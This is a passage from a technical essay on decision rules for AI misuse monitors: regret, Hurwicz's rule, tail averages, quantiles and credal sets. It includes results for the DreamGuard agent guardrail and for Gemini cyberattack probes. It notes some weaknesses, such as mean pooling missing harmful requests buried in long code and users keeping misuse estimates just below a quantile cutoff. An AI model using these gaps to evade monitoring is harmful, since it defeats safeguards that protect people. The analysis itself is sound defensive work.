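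| Action | Loss, legitimate user | Loss, misuser | Regret, legitimate user | Regret, misuser | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Block | 2 | 99 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Suspend | 12 | 90 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Suspension has the largest maximum regret, so the monitor doesn't choose it. But adding the option makes the monitor block when it would otherwise answer. A software update that added a suspend button could make the monitor refuse every student who asked about password recovery, without suspending anyone.

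The decision changes because suspension lowers the best attainable loss under misuse from 99 to 90, which adds 9 to the regret of both answering and blocking in that case. Answering is still 2 units better than blocking when the user is legitimate and 1 unit worse when the user is a misuser. If suspending a legitimate user still carries a loss of 12, any suspension that prevents between 1 and 12 units more harm than blocking changes the decision in the same way.

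Letting the monitor choose at random doesn't remove the dependence. Before the update, it blocks a third of users and answers the rest. Afterwards it blocks no one, suspends five users in eleven and answers the rest.

Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Savage compares switching between existing options when a new one appears to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you'll take a duck instead of a chicken. Minimising expected harm avoids the problem, because adding an option doesn't change the expected loss of the others.

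### Replies from defenders of regret

Savage accepts that the rule does not find the best action and defends it only as a rule of thumb for people who cannot settle on probabilities. The rule is most persuasive when the greatest regret is small, and it can also work as a compromise within a group. For example, a banquet committee about to order chicken might settle on duck after hearing that goose is available.

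A monitor's operator also has to balance competing complaints. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of research on policy choice, interprets worst-case regret as the greatest compensation a policymaker may have to pay. On that interpretation, the change from answering to blocking makes some sense, because a theft victim has more to complain about if the operator could have suspended the thief's account than if blocking had been the strongest measure available. But the prospect of larger claims doesn't make blocking any better for the people involved.

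In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski argues that a rule's dependence on which actions are available matters only if it makes people worse off. When minimax regret selects a single action, no other action is at least as good in every state and better in some. This property rules out plainly wasteful choices, but it rules out neither answering nor blocking in the password example, so it is no reason for the monitor to switch between them.

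Manski's 2026 paper gives a more practical argument. When a decision depends on imperfect data, regret equals the probability of a mistake multiplied by the loss from it, so minimax regret accounts for both kinds of mistake and how bad each one is. Conventional statistical tests limit one kind of mistake to a fixed rate, often 5%, whatever the consequences. An operator who caps false positives at 1% and then catches as much misuse as possible is open to the same criticism. Manski claims only that minimax regret is a reasonable way to choose, and takes the list of available actions as given, so for a monitor much depends on which actions someone decides to include.

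Another defense of minimax regret is that only some added options can change the decision. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains eight axioms from the economist Jörg Stoye that together imply minimax regret. Under one of them, if an existing option is at least as good as a new one in every state, adding the new one cannot change the decision unless the decision maker selects it. Suppose suspension left a loss of 99.5 under misuse instead of 90. Blocking would then be better than suspension in both states, adding suspension would not change the regrets of the existing actions, and the monitor would still answer. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this protects the rule from decoys, which are inferior options added to make another option look better. Suspension with a loss of 90 is not a decoy, because it is the best action against a misuser.

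Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats dependence on the menu as a sign that the decision maker perceives ambiguity. A monitor with one value of p could minimize expected regret without depending on the menu, but one that minimized its greatest expected regret over several plausible values could still depend on it. Even given this explanation, an operator who finds menu dependence unacceptable can reject the axioms that permit it.

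*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) takes a middle position. It requires the ranking of options to be independent of the menu when their outcomes depend only on what the decision maker will observe, and allows the ranking to depend on regret in other cases.

### Regret in online learning

Machine learning uses "regret" for a different quantity. In online learning, where an algorithm makes repeated decisions and learns as it goes, regret usually means

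total loss of the algorithm − total loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight.

Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations, of which 1% are misuse, with the same losses as in the standing example. Always answering causes a total loss of 10,000 and always blocking 19,800, so always answering is the better fixed policy. A learning monitor with a total loss of 10,500 therefore has a regret of 500, or 0.05 per conversation. With many online learning algorithms, this average provably approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

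A monitor that answered everyone would have no regret by this measure, although it would help all 100 misusers. Savage's regret for answering is 100 in each of those conversations, because it is measured against the best action for that particular user. A low-regret guarantee from online learning therefore does not limit the maximum regret in a single conversation. Most such algorithms also need data on losses after each action, which the operator rarely gets from a blocked user.

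## Do Hurwicz's rule and tail averages give a sound middle course?

In the standing example, minimax regret blocks every user, as the worst-case rule does. An operator who finds that too strict, but doesn't trust any estimate of p, might want a compromise between the best outcome and the worst. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed one in 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that he was interested in decisions where the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities.

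Stated in losses, the rule gives each action a score:

score = α × (greatest possible loss) + (1 − α) × (smallest possible loss).

The monitor takes the action with the lower score. The pessimism weight, α, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 this is the worst-case rule, and at 0 only the best outcome counts. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) also puts α on the worst outcome, but many texts put it on the best, including *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) and *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020). If an operator copied α = 0.1 from one of those texts into the formula above, a monitor meant to be very cautious would be very permissive.

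### One weight, two decisions

Answering has a smallest loss of 0 and a largest loss of 100, so its score is 100α. If the monitor compares this score with a fixed loss of 2 for blocking, it blocks when α is above 0.02.

If the monitor applies the rule to both actions, blocking scores 2α, because it causes a loss of 2 for a legitimate user and 0 for a misuser. Since 100α is greater than 2α for every positive α, the monitor blocks everyone, even at α = 0.001.

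This happens because the worst outcome of each action involves a different user. At α = 0.01, the thief gets a weight of 0.01 in the score for answering but 0.99 in the score for blocking, because stopping a thief is the best outcome of blocking. No single value of p would produce both weights.

The result also depends on the assumption that blocking a misuser leaves no loss at all. If four in ten blocked misusers rephrase and succeed, blocking leaves a loss of 40, and the misuser is now the worst case for both actions. The monitor blocks when

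100α > 40α + 2(1 − α), which means α > 2/62, or about 3.2%.

That is also the break-even probability under expected harm when four in ten get through. In this case α takes the place of p, so an operator who adopted the rule to avoid estimating p still has to choose the same number, and has no traffic data to check it against.

Applying Hurwicz's rule to harm scores doesn't help much either. Most samples contain at least one harmless branch, so the lowest score is close to 0 and the Hurwicz score is close to α times the highest. With α at 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, the monitor stops any conversation in which a branch scores above about 0.8. This is the worst-case rule with a higher threshold, and the monitor still blocks more often as it samples more branches.

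### Why only the extremes count

Hurwicz's rule gives the same score to a conversation with a 1% share of harmful branches and one with a 40% share if their best branches are equally good and their worst equally bad. Hurwicz proved that this follows from conditions that seem reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the probabilities. The result depends mainly on two of them: neither relabeling the branches nor splitting one branch into two with identical outcomes should change the score.

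Suppose there are three branches. Option A causes a loss of 100 in the first branch and none in the other two. Option B causes no loss in the first and 100 in each of the others. Under each option, the last two branches have the same loss, so we can merge them. Each option then has one branch with a loss of 100 and one with no loss. The options differ only in how the branches are labelled, so they must rank equally. By the same steps, one harmful branch out of a hundred is exactly as bad as ninety-nine. If more harm never improves an option's rank, every number in between must be equally bad.

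*Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) turns this into an impossibility theorem. Relabeling option B gives an option C that causes a loss of 100 in the first two branches and none in the third. A and C must therefore rank equally, even though C is worse than A in the second branch and no better in the others. Anyone who thinks A should rank above C has to give up one of the other conditions, and Gustafsson would give up the one about splitting.

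A monitor can avoid the dilemma if it has even rough probabilities. Relabeling is harmless only when there is no evidence that one branch is more likely than another, and a simulator writing coursework sixty times as often as theft is such evidence. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) describes another proposal by Hurwicz, which applies the weights to the highest and lowest expected losses over a range of probabilities. This lets the monitor take such evidence into account.

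### What each classical rule gives up

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares the classical rules by the axioms they satisfy. The table below covers four of those axioms and, in its last row, the stronger dominance condition that Gustafsson uses. "Equal weighting" means treating all branches as equally likely and minimizing the average loss. The column for Hurwicz's rule assumes α is strictly between 0 and 1.

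| Condition | Worst case | Hurwicz | Minimax regret | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option never reorders the others | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Splitting a branch into identical parts changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding the same loss to every action in one branch changes nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A coin toss between two equally ranked actions is no worse than either | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
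| An action that is never worse and sometimes better ranks higher | No | No | No | Yes |

The third row concerns harm that the monitor can't prevent, as in the earlier case where blocking a misuser still left a loss of 99. In that case the worst-case rule blocks, and so does Hurwicz's rule when α is above two thirds. Without those 99 units of unavoidable harm, both rules would answer, even though blocking would reduce the misuser's harm by the same amount.

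Hurwicz's rule fails three of the five conditions, more than any other rule in the table, and is the only one that fails the coin-toss condition. In Milnor's results, as Maskin restates them, adding that condition to the basic axioms that Hurwicz's rule satisfies leaves only the worst-case rule.

Even the proof that derives the worst-case rule from axioms needs an assumption that a monitor may not meet. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that the outcomes possible in different states must overlap to some extent. If every loss under misuse is between 90 and 100 and every loss with a legitimate user is between 0 and 12, a rule that ignores misusers satisfies the same axioms. An operator with such losses can't justify the worst-case rule from the axioms alone.

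### When the simulator splits a branch

Equal weighting satisfies every condition in the table except the one about splitting. Denœux illustrates the problem with an investor who gives three economic scenarios equal weight and picks a stock. If the investor splits one scenario into versions with and without life on Mars, that scenario counts twice, and the investor picks a different stock.

A simulator can do the same thing to a monitor, as in the earlier example of 99 kinds of homework and repair. With the running example's losses and one harmful branch, a monitor that weights branches equally blocks if the simulator lists fewer than fifty legitimate branches and answers if the simulator lists more than fifty.

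Ordinary sampling doesn't have this problem. If the simulator draws branches independently and the monitor averages all of them, dividing coursework into algebra and history also divides its frequency, so the average stays the same. The problem arises when someone asks the simulator for "twenty different continuations", or removes near-duplicates to reduce calls to the judge. A hundred draws in the standing example would contain about sixty coursework branches and one theft. Removing duplicates leaves four branches and raises theft from 1% of the sample to 25%. An operator who removes duplicates should record how many draws each remaining branch represents.

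Gustafsson considers a principled way to count states, which treats two as distinct only if some possible action would have different outcomes in them. But such an action nearly always exists. For example, a reply that recommends a particular textbook helps the algebra student but not the history student. The number of states would probably become very large, as Gustafsson admits.

### Tail averages

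A tail average uses the probabilities that Hurwicz's rule leaves out. It is the mean loss over the worst fraction τ of outcomes, and in finance it is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). At τ = 1 it equals the expected loss, and as τ approaches 0 it approaches the greatest possible loss.

In the standing example, the harmful branch has a probability of 0.01. If τ is larger than 0.01, the worst share consists of the harmful branch plus some harmless ones, so answering has a tail average of 0.01 × 100 / τ, or 1/τ. Blocking has a tail average of 2 unless τ is above 0.99.

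| τ | Answer | Block | Decision at p = 1% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.98 | Answer | 1.96% |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 2 | Answer | 1.5% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | Tie | 1% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 2 | Block | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2 | Block | 0.02% |

The monitor answers only when τ is above one half. An operator who set τ to 5% because it sounds moderately cautious would block everyone whose p was above 0.1%.

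The last column also shows that a tail average behaves much like expected harm with a larger H. Setting τ to 0.1 has nearly the same effect as multiplying the loss from misuse by ten, as long as the harmful branches fit inside the tail. Once they fill it, adding more doesn't change the average. With τ at 0.1, harmful shares of 10% and 40% both give a tail average of 100. This is still better than Hurwicz's rule, which gives the same score to harmful shares of 1% and 40%.

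A tail average does something new when τ is smaller than p and some misuse is much worse than the rest, because it then gives the worst misuse more weight. In the earlier example, one misuser in ten opened a payroll (a loss of 910) and the others opened a roommate's file (a loss of 10), for an average loss of 100. At τ = 0.005, the tail average is 190, because the payroll cases make up a fifth of the tail.

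People usually use a tail average because they fear a disastrous total, such as a year with far more misuse than expected. Applying the rule to one conversation at a time does not address that fear. Suppose a service answers 10,000 independent conversations like the standing example. Its expected total loss is 10,000, and in the worst 5% of such periods the total averages roughly 12,000. Blocking everyone causes a loss of about 19,800 in almost any period. An operator who cared about the worst 5% of totals should therefore answer, but applying the same τ to each conversation blocks every user. The argument for caution is stronger if misuse comes in waves, for example because attackers share a method that works, since this makes bad totals more likely.

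With few samples, the tail average also stops being a middle course. At τ = 0.1, the tail of ten branches is only the worst branch. Suppose the judge is perfect and the monitor blocks when the tail average of the harm scores is above 0.5. It then blocks a user with a 1% chance of misuse about 10% of the time. With 300 branches, the tail contains thirty, and the monitor almost never blocks that user. Like an ordinary average, a tail average improves as the monitor samples more branches.

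### Quantiles, top-k means and log-sum-exp

Three other rules offer a similar adjustment. A top-k mean averages the k highest scores, so it is the tail average of the sample with τ = k/N. A quantile is the score below which a chosen share of the branches fall. The median is the 50% quantile. Log-sum-exp gives higher scores exponentially more weight:

(1/b) × log of the average of exp(b × score).

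The parameter b sets how strongly the rule favors high scores. The table shows the result of each rule for twenty branches, of which either one or eight score 0.95 and the rest score 0.02.

| Rule | What the parameter does | One high score | Eight high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Top-k mean, k = 5 | k = N gives the mean, k = 1 the maximum | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Log-sum-exp, b = 5 | b near 0 gives the mean, large b the maximum | 0.38 | 0.77 |
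| 90% quantile | 50% gives the median, 100% the maximum | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | α = 0 gives the minimum, α = 1 the maximum | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Maximum | None | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the single high score is the judge's mistake, the "one high score" column shows how much that mistake affects each rule. The error moves the mean by a twentieth of its size and the top-5 mean by a fifth. It doesn't move the 90% quantile, because that rule can tolerate two wrong scores out of twenty. The effect on log-sum-exp depends on b, with the same error producing 0.09 at b = 1 and 0.65 at b = 10.

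But the single high score may also be correct, and the monitor can't determine this from the number alone, so a rule that ignores one score in twenty when it is wrong will also ignore it when it is right. Quantiles are the extreme case. A monitor that compares the 95% quantile of the losses from each action will answer a user with a 4% chance of misuse and block one with a 6% chance, whether the harm is a stolen diary or an epidemic. Someone who knew the chosen quantile could try to keep the forecast chance of misuse just below the cutoff. In StreamGuard's comparison, the median and the beta mean both missed more unsafe replies than the ordinary mean did.

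An operator can easily set k or b wrongly. A fixed k becomes stricter as the sample grows, since five branches are 25% of a sample of 20 but only 1% of a sample of 500. The right b depends on the units of loss. In the standing example, log-sum-exp blocks when b is above about 0.013, but if the operator recorded losses in units ten times as large, the threshold would be about 0.13. The parameters of Hurwicz's rule, quantiles and tail averages don't depend on the units.

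All of these rules except log-sum-exp belong to a family that Denœux calls ordered weighted averages, which sort the scores and give each rank a fixed weight. The fuzzy-logic researcher Ronald Yager proposed a measure called the "degree of optimism" that summarizes those weights in one number. The mean and Hurwicz's rule at α = 0.5 both have a degree of 0.5, yet for the same single high score, the mean gives 0.07 and Hurwicz's rule gives 0.49. An operator who calls a monitor "moderately cautious" has therefore said very little about what it will do.

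### DreamGuard combines several warnings

DreamGuard, the agent monitor built by Lin, Yu and colleagues, combines different kinds of evidence about one predicted future. Before each action, it predicts a compact numerical summary of the state that would follow. From this it estimates an immediate-hazard score, for danger from the action itself, and a prefix-risk score, for danger that has been building up during the run. It smooths the prefix-risk score in two ways, with a moving average and with a plain average of the last few steps. Then it fuses the three numbers with a noisy-or rule, which in its usual form is

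1 − (1 − w₁ × immediate hazard) × (1 − w₂ × moving average) × (1 − w₃ × recent average).

With all weights at 1, a noisy-or combines scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 into 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.66. That is higher than any of the three scores, so an unweighted noisy-or is stricter than the maximum. Noisy-or suits independent warnings. But two of DreamGuard's inputs come from the same prefix-risk estimates, so one mistake can raise both, although the tuned weights may correct for some of this.

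Lin, Yu and colleagues set the threshold for holding an action by recording the highest fused score in each of many safe runs. With 100 safe runs and a 5% target for false alarms, the threshold is the 96th-lowest of those maxima. This limits false alarms per run instead of per step, so they don't accumulate over a long run, provided that new runs resemble the calibration runs.

| Test collection | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs stopped |
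|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |

DreamGuard's training and calibration data came from SafetyDrift, a collection in which danger builds up over many steps. In 96.3% of the unsafe held-out runs, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action, on average 3.6 steps ahead. Its false alarm rate of 3.7% is probably one false alarm among 27 safe runs, since all the false alarm rates reported for SafetyDrift are multiples of 1/27.

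On AgentDojo, the same thresholds stopped nearly a third of safe runs. Llama-Guard-4-12B, a general safety classifier, caught 67.4% of unsafe runs there and stopped only 6.3% of safe ones. If 1% of runs were misuse and the losses were those in the standing example, Llama-Guard would prevent a net loss of 0.55 per run and DreamGuard 0.19. Lin, Yu and colleagues suggest recalibrating on data from each new setting.

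DreamGuard also ran live with a GPT-5.1 agent on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. The safety rate rose from 18.75% without a guardrail to 72.92% with DreamGuard, while the utility rate on harmless cases fell from 94.23% to 90.38%. The best competing guardrail, TS-Guard, had the same utility rate as DreamGuard but handled three fewer unsafe cases safely.

Smoothing over time seems to help. Without it, DreamGuard caught 70.1% of unsafe ASSE-Security runs instead of 77.2%, and stopped slightly more of the safe ones. But no reported experiment replaces the noisy-or with a mean or a maximum, so it's unclear whether that choice matters. The results also don't show how well the same fusion would work on forecasts of what a user wants, because DreamGuard judges an agent's actions.

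### Averages and maxima in the Gemini probes

The clearest comparisons of averages with maxima come from monitors that don't forecast. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes score each token of the text a user has already sent, then pool the scores into one. A look-ahead monitor has a similar problem, but it pools scores from branches instead of tokens.

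Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, a harmful request appeared before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code.

| Pooling method | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long inputs | False alarms, short inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
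| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 1.01% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 0.3% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% |

The mean fails on long inputs because it dilutes short requests. A 500-token request is about 0.06% of a 900,000-token prompt. MultiMax takes the highest-scoring token for each of several scoring units and adds up the results. This prevents dilution, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. A version with twenty scoring units raised false alarms on 82.14% of harmless long inputs.

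The fairest comparison is between the two linear probes, because they use the same trained scores and differ only in their thresholds and how they pool the scores. With a maximum instead of the mean, the probe caught nearly all the long attacks, but its false alarm rate on harmless conversations about cybersecurity rose from 8.20% to 75.41%.

Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that uses the maximum of rolling means for further tests. It takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so a short harmful passage can set off an alarm but a single odd token can't. The probe also scores tokens with a small neural network, so pooling doesn't explain all of its advantage over the linear probes. The same probe with MultiMax pooling did about as well overall, but its results varied more between training runs.

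The choice also reflects the losses they assumed. Their overall measure weights the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. With the standing example's losses, that ratio would be right for a service where about 0.2% of conversations are misuse. An operator who expected more misuse, or worse harm from it, might prefer MultiMax.

A look-ahead monitor can't copy the rolling window directly, because its branches have no natural order. It could group the branches by what the user is trying to do, average the scores within each group and use the highest average. If one of twelve coursework branches wrongly scores 0.95 and the others score 0.02, the group's average is 0.10. Three theft branches that all score 0.95 would still stop the conversation. But a theft branch that appears only once forms its own group, so a single wrong score can still trigger the monitor.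 The result also depends on how finely the simulator divides users' purposes, so the operator would have to fix the groups in advance and check that splitting one doesn't change the decision.

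## What if the branch probabilities are themselves uncertain?

Expected harm and tail averages both take the simulator's probabilities as given. For a monitor of whole conversations, those probabilities are forecasts of what people will do next, which are often wrong even when nobody is hiding anything.

In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model can predict a user's next move in real conversations with chatbots. They sorted messages into six kinds of move, such as starting a new task, correcting the assistant or accepting its answer. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, agreed with expert labels 71% of the time before it saw the message and 88% after. Chance agreement would have been about 30%.

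A monitor's task is harder than the study's, which left out toxic conversations and labeled what a message does in the conversation rather than what the user wants to achieve. If the assistant asks what type of file is locked, a thief and the file's owner will both supply the detail, and their replies will get the same label.

Luo's 79% for ordinary errands is also less impressive than it looks, because the model chose five guesses from only eight possible intents. Always listing the five most common intents covered 78%. The model had a larger advantage with a single guess, which was right 40% of the time, compared with 22% for always guessing the most common intent.

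An operator may therefore have good reason to think that p lies between 0.2% and 5%, but not to pick a particular number in that range. In the standing example, answering has an expected loss between 0.2 and 5, and blocking has a loss between 1.9 and 1.996. The break-even probability of about 2% is inside the range, so the operator can't use expected harm to decide until someone chooses a value for p.

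### The same number from different evidence

Suppose two services both estimate that 1% of people who ask about password recovery are misusers. One has checked what happened after 100,000 similar conversations, and the other has only an estimate from a simulator. A monitor that acts on expected harm treats the two estimates the same way.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people would not treat uncertain probabilities like known ones. In one of his examples, two urns each hold 100 balls, all either red or black. The first urn has 50 of each color, and nobody knows the proportions in the second. Correctly betting on the color of a ball drawn from an urn wins $100. Many people don't mind which color they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color it is.

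No single set of probabilities fits these choices. Preferring the first urn for red implies that the chance of red in the second is below a half, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 1.

Whether the preference is a mistake is still debatable. Ellsberg thought that people would stand by it after reflection, but he also mentioned decision theorist Howard Raiffa's view that they might need more practice in following Savage's axioms. A coin toss gives Raiffa's view some support, because someone who tosses a coin to choose a color has an even chance of winning from the second urn, whatever it contains. Ellsberg's participants could not do this because they were never free to choose both the urn and the color.

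### Credal sets

A credal set contains every probability distribution that the evidence leaves plausible. In the standing example, it can be just a range for p. A single value means the operator is sure of the probability, and a range from 0 to 1 means the operator knows nothing about it.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, defines the set as every distribution that satisfies a list of constraints. An operator could require, for example, that coursework be at least as likely as theft, without giving a probability for either.

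Levi argues in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* that people need such sets to defend a change in their prior probabilities without begging the question. If one analyst puts the probability of misuse at 0.2% and another puts it at 5%, they can't start their inquiry from either number without assuming part of what they are trying to find out. A set that contains both numbers lets them start from what they agree on.

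An operator could build a set by running several simulators. If three simulators put p at 0.2%, 1% and 5%, the set runs from 0.2% to 5%. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) uses this method with five versions of one model, each fine-tuned with different settings. The method is simple, but adding another simulator can only widen the range, just as adding a branch can only raise the highest harm score. Simulators trained on the same data may also share an error, so a narrow range can still miss the true value.

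A likelihood region builds the set from past cases instead. It keeps every value of p that explains the record nearly as well as the best-fitting value does. The measure is

relative likelihood of p = (probability of the record at p) / (probability of the record at the best-fitting value),

and the set contains each p whose relative likelihood is at least some plausibility cutoff. The table uses a cutoff of 0.15, which gives roughly a 95% confidence interval when there are plenty of data.

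| Similar past conversations | Cases of misuse | Best estimate of p | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.06% to 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.7% |

The last two rows have the same best estimate, but 100 conversations are too few to decide whether the monitor should answer. With 1,000, the whole range is below the break-even, so the monitor should answer no matter which value in the range is right.

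*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea separately to each new case. The method weights every past case by its similarity to the new one, measured by a neural network's internal representation, and uses the total weight as the number of cases. A conversation unlike anything in the records therefore gets a wide range. In tests on images of blood cells, the method's sets of probabilities grew substantially as the researchers corrupted the images and the classifier's accuracy fell, while those from other methods barely grew.

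A monitor's operator would also need to know which past conversations were misuse. Often nobody knows, particularly when the monitor blocked the user.

### Applying the rules to a range of probabilities

The classical rules have versions that use credal sets. These versions compare the expected losses under different distributions in the set, rather than the losses in different branches. The table applies them to the standing example, with p between 0.2% and 5%.

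| Rule | Answer | Block | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm at p = 1% | 1.00 | 1.98 | Answer |
| Gamma-maximin | 5.00 | 1.996 | Block |
| Minimax regret over the set | 3.10 | 1.80 | Block |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.25 | 1.40 | 1.92 | Answer |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.5 | 2.60 | 1.95 | Block |

Gamma-maximin chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the set. Here the decision depends almost entirely on the top of the range, and the monitor blocks whenever the top is above about 2%. If the range runs from 0 to 1, Gamma-maximin is the ordinary worst-case rule.

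Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its best-known justification. Ordinary expected utility theory requires that mixing two options with the same third option never change which of the two a person prefers. People with Ellsberg's preferences violate this axiom, and Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken it to apply only when the third option has the same result in every state. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a random mixture of two equally ranked options is at least as good as either. A person's preferences satisfy these two axioms and some standard ones exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of distributions.

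Uncertainty aversion makes sense for the monitor because blocking at random can protect it when p is unknown. The random blocking described earlier has an expected loss of 1.96 at every value of p, slightly below the worst-case expected loss of 1.996 from always blocking, though repeated attempts can erase the gain.

The theorem is less helpful for choosing the set of distributions. The set only has to reproduce a person's preferences, so it may leave out distributions that the evidence allows. An operator could use a range of 0.5% to 1.5%, decide to answer, and still satisfy all the axioms.

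Minimax regret over the set calculates each action's regret at every value of p, then picks the action whose greatest regret is smallest. Answering has its greatest regret at 5% (5 − 1.9 = 3.1) and blocking at 0.2% (1.996 − 0.2 = 1.796). With two actions, this is the same as comparing the middle of the range with the break-even probability. The middle here is 2.6%, which is above break-even, so the monitor blocks. If the range were 0.2% to 3%, the middle would be 1.6% and the monitor would answer, whereas under Gamma-maximin it would still block. Ordinary minimax regret treats thieves and students as equally likely because it lets p range from 0 to 1, and the middle of that range is 50%.

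Alpha-maxmin applies Hurwicz's rule to the highest and lowest expected losses. The score is 0.2 + 4.8α for answering and 1.9 + 0.096α for blocking, so the monitor blocks when α is above about 0.36. Under the original rule, it blocked everyone at any α above zero. The probability range fixes this because it excludes certainty that the user is a thief.

Ellsberg proposed a similar compromise, which takes a weighted average of the expected result at the best estimate and the worst result over the set. With a best estimate of 1%, the monitor answers if that estimate gets a weight above about 0.75. This weight is easier to interpret than α because it represents confidence in the estimate and should rise as the evidence improves.

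### Rules that may leave both actions open

Three other rules discard the actions that the evidence counts against, and may leave more than one:

- Interval dominance discards an action if its smallest expected loss is greater than the largest expected loss of some other action.
- Maximality, from the statistician Peter Walley, discards an action if some other action has a smaller expected loss under every distribution in the set.
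- E-admissibility, from Levi, keeps an action only if it has the smallest expected loss under at least one distribution in the set.

None of them discards either action in the standing example, because answering is better at 0.2% and blocking is better at 5%.

Interval dominance can keep a clearly worse action that the other two rules reject. In the earlier case where blocking a misuser still leaves a loss of 99, the expected loss is between 0.2 and 5 for answering and between 2.2 and 6.9 for blocking. The intervals overlap, so interval dominance keeps both actions. But the overlap comes from comparing answering at one value of p with blocking at another. At any single value in the range, answering is better by at least 1.85, so maximality and E-admissibility keep only answering.

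Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two actions. To show how they can differ, Troffaes uses six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The payoffs are gains, so larger numbers are better.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected gain | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
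| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Gamma-maximin, maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Gamma-maximin selects bet 5 because its guaranteed gain is higher than the lowest expected gain of any other bet. Yet bet 5 isn't the best choice at any chance of heads. Someone who took bet 2 one time in five and bet 3 otherwise would have an expected gain of 2.40 whichever way the coin landed. Troffaes sees it as an advantage of E-admissibility that no such mixture can beat a bet the rule keeps.

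A monitor with a third action could have the same problem. Suppose a vague answer has a loss of 1.98 whoever the user is. Under Gamma-maximin, the monitor gives the vague answer, because 1.98 is less than 1.996. But at every value of p, either a full answer or a block has an expected loss of at most 1.96.

### Is it a defect to return no single answer?

A monitor can't both send a reply and withhold it, so a rule that leaves both actions open needs a default, which then decides all the difficult cases. If the default is to block, the monitor blocks whenever the top of the range is above the break-even, which is nearly the same as Gamma-maximin. If the default is to answer, it blocks only when the whole range is above the break-even. An operator who adopts maximality to avoid choosing how cautious to be still makes that choice by setting the default.

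The rule can still be useful because it separates the decisions that the evidence supports from those that depend on the default. Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility leave fewer actions open as the set shrinks, while Gamma-maximin usually selects a single action even under complete ignorance. In a log of Gamma-maximin decisions, two blocks would look identical even if one followed a thousand similar cases and the other followed none. An operator could instead use maximality to record which decisions the evidence supports, and Gamma-maximin as the default for the rest. Troffaes proves that maximality always keeps the action Gamma-maximin selects, so the two never conflict.

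If the range for p includes the break-even, both actions remain open, which is also a good reason to consider a third, such as asking the user a question or sending the case to a human reviewer. Learning more about p might then change the decision, whereas it would not if the whole range were on one side of the break-even and p stayed within it.

This works less well for very serious harms. If misuse causes a loss of 100,000, the break-even is 0.002%. With a cutoff of 0.15, the operator would need about 95,000 similar conversations without misuse before the top of the range fell below the break-even. Nearly every such request would leave both actions open or justify blocking, so the rule would do little to help the operator decide which to investigate.

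### Combining uncertainty about p with caution about outcomes

A credal set protects against a wrong estimate of p, and a tail average gives extra weight to the worst outcomes once p is known. Löhr and colleagues combine the two. Their rule has one setting for each: the tail share τ and the plausibility cutoff, which they call alpha, although it is not Hurwicz's pessimism weight. The rule minimizes

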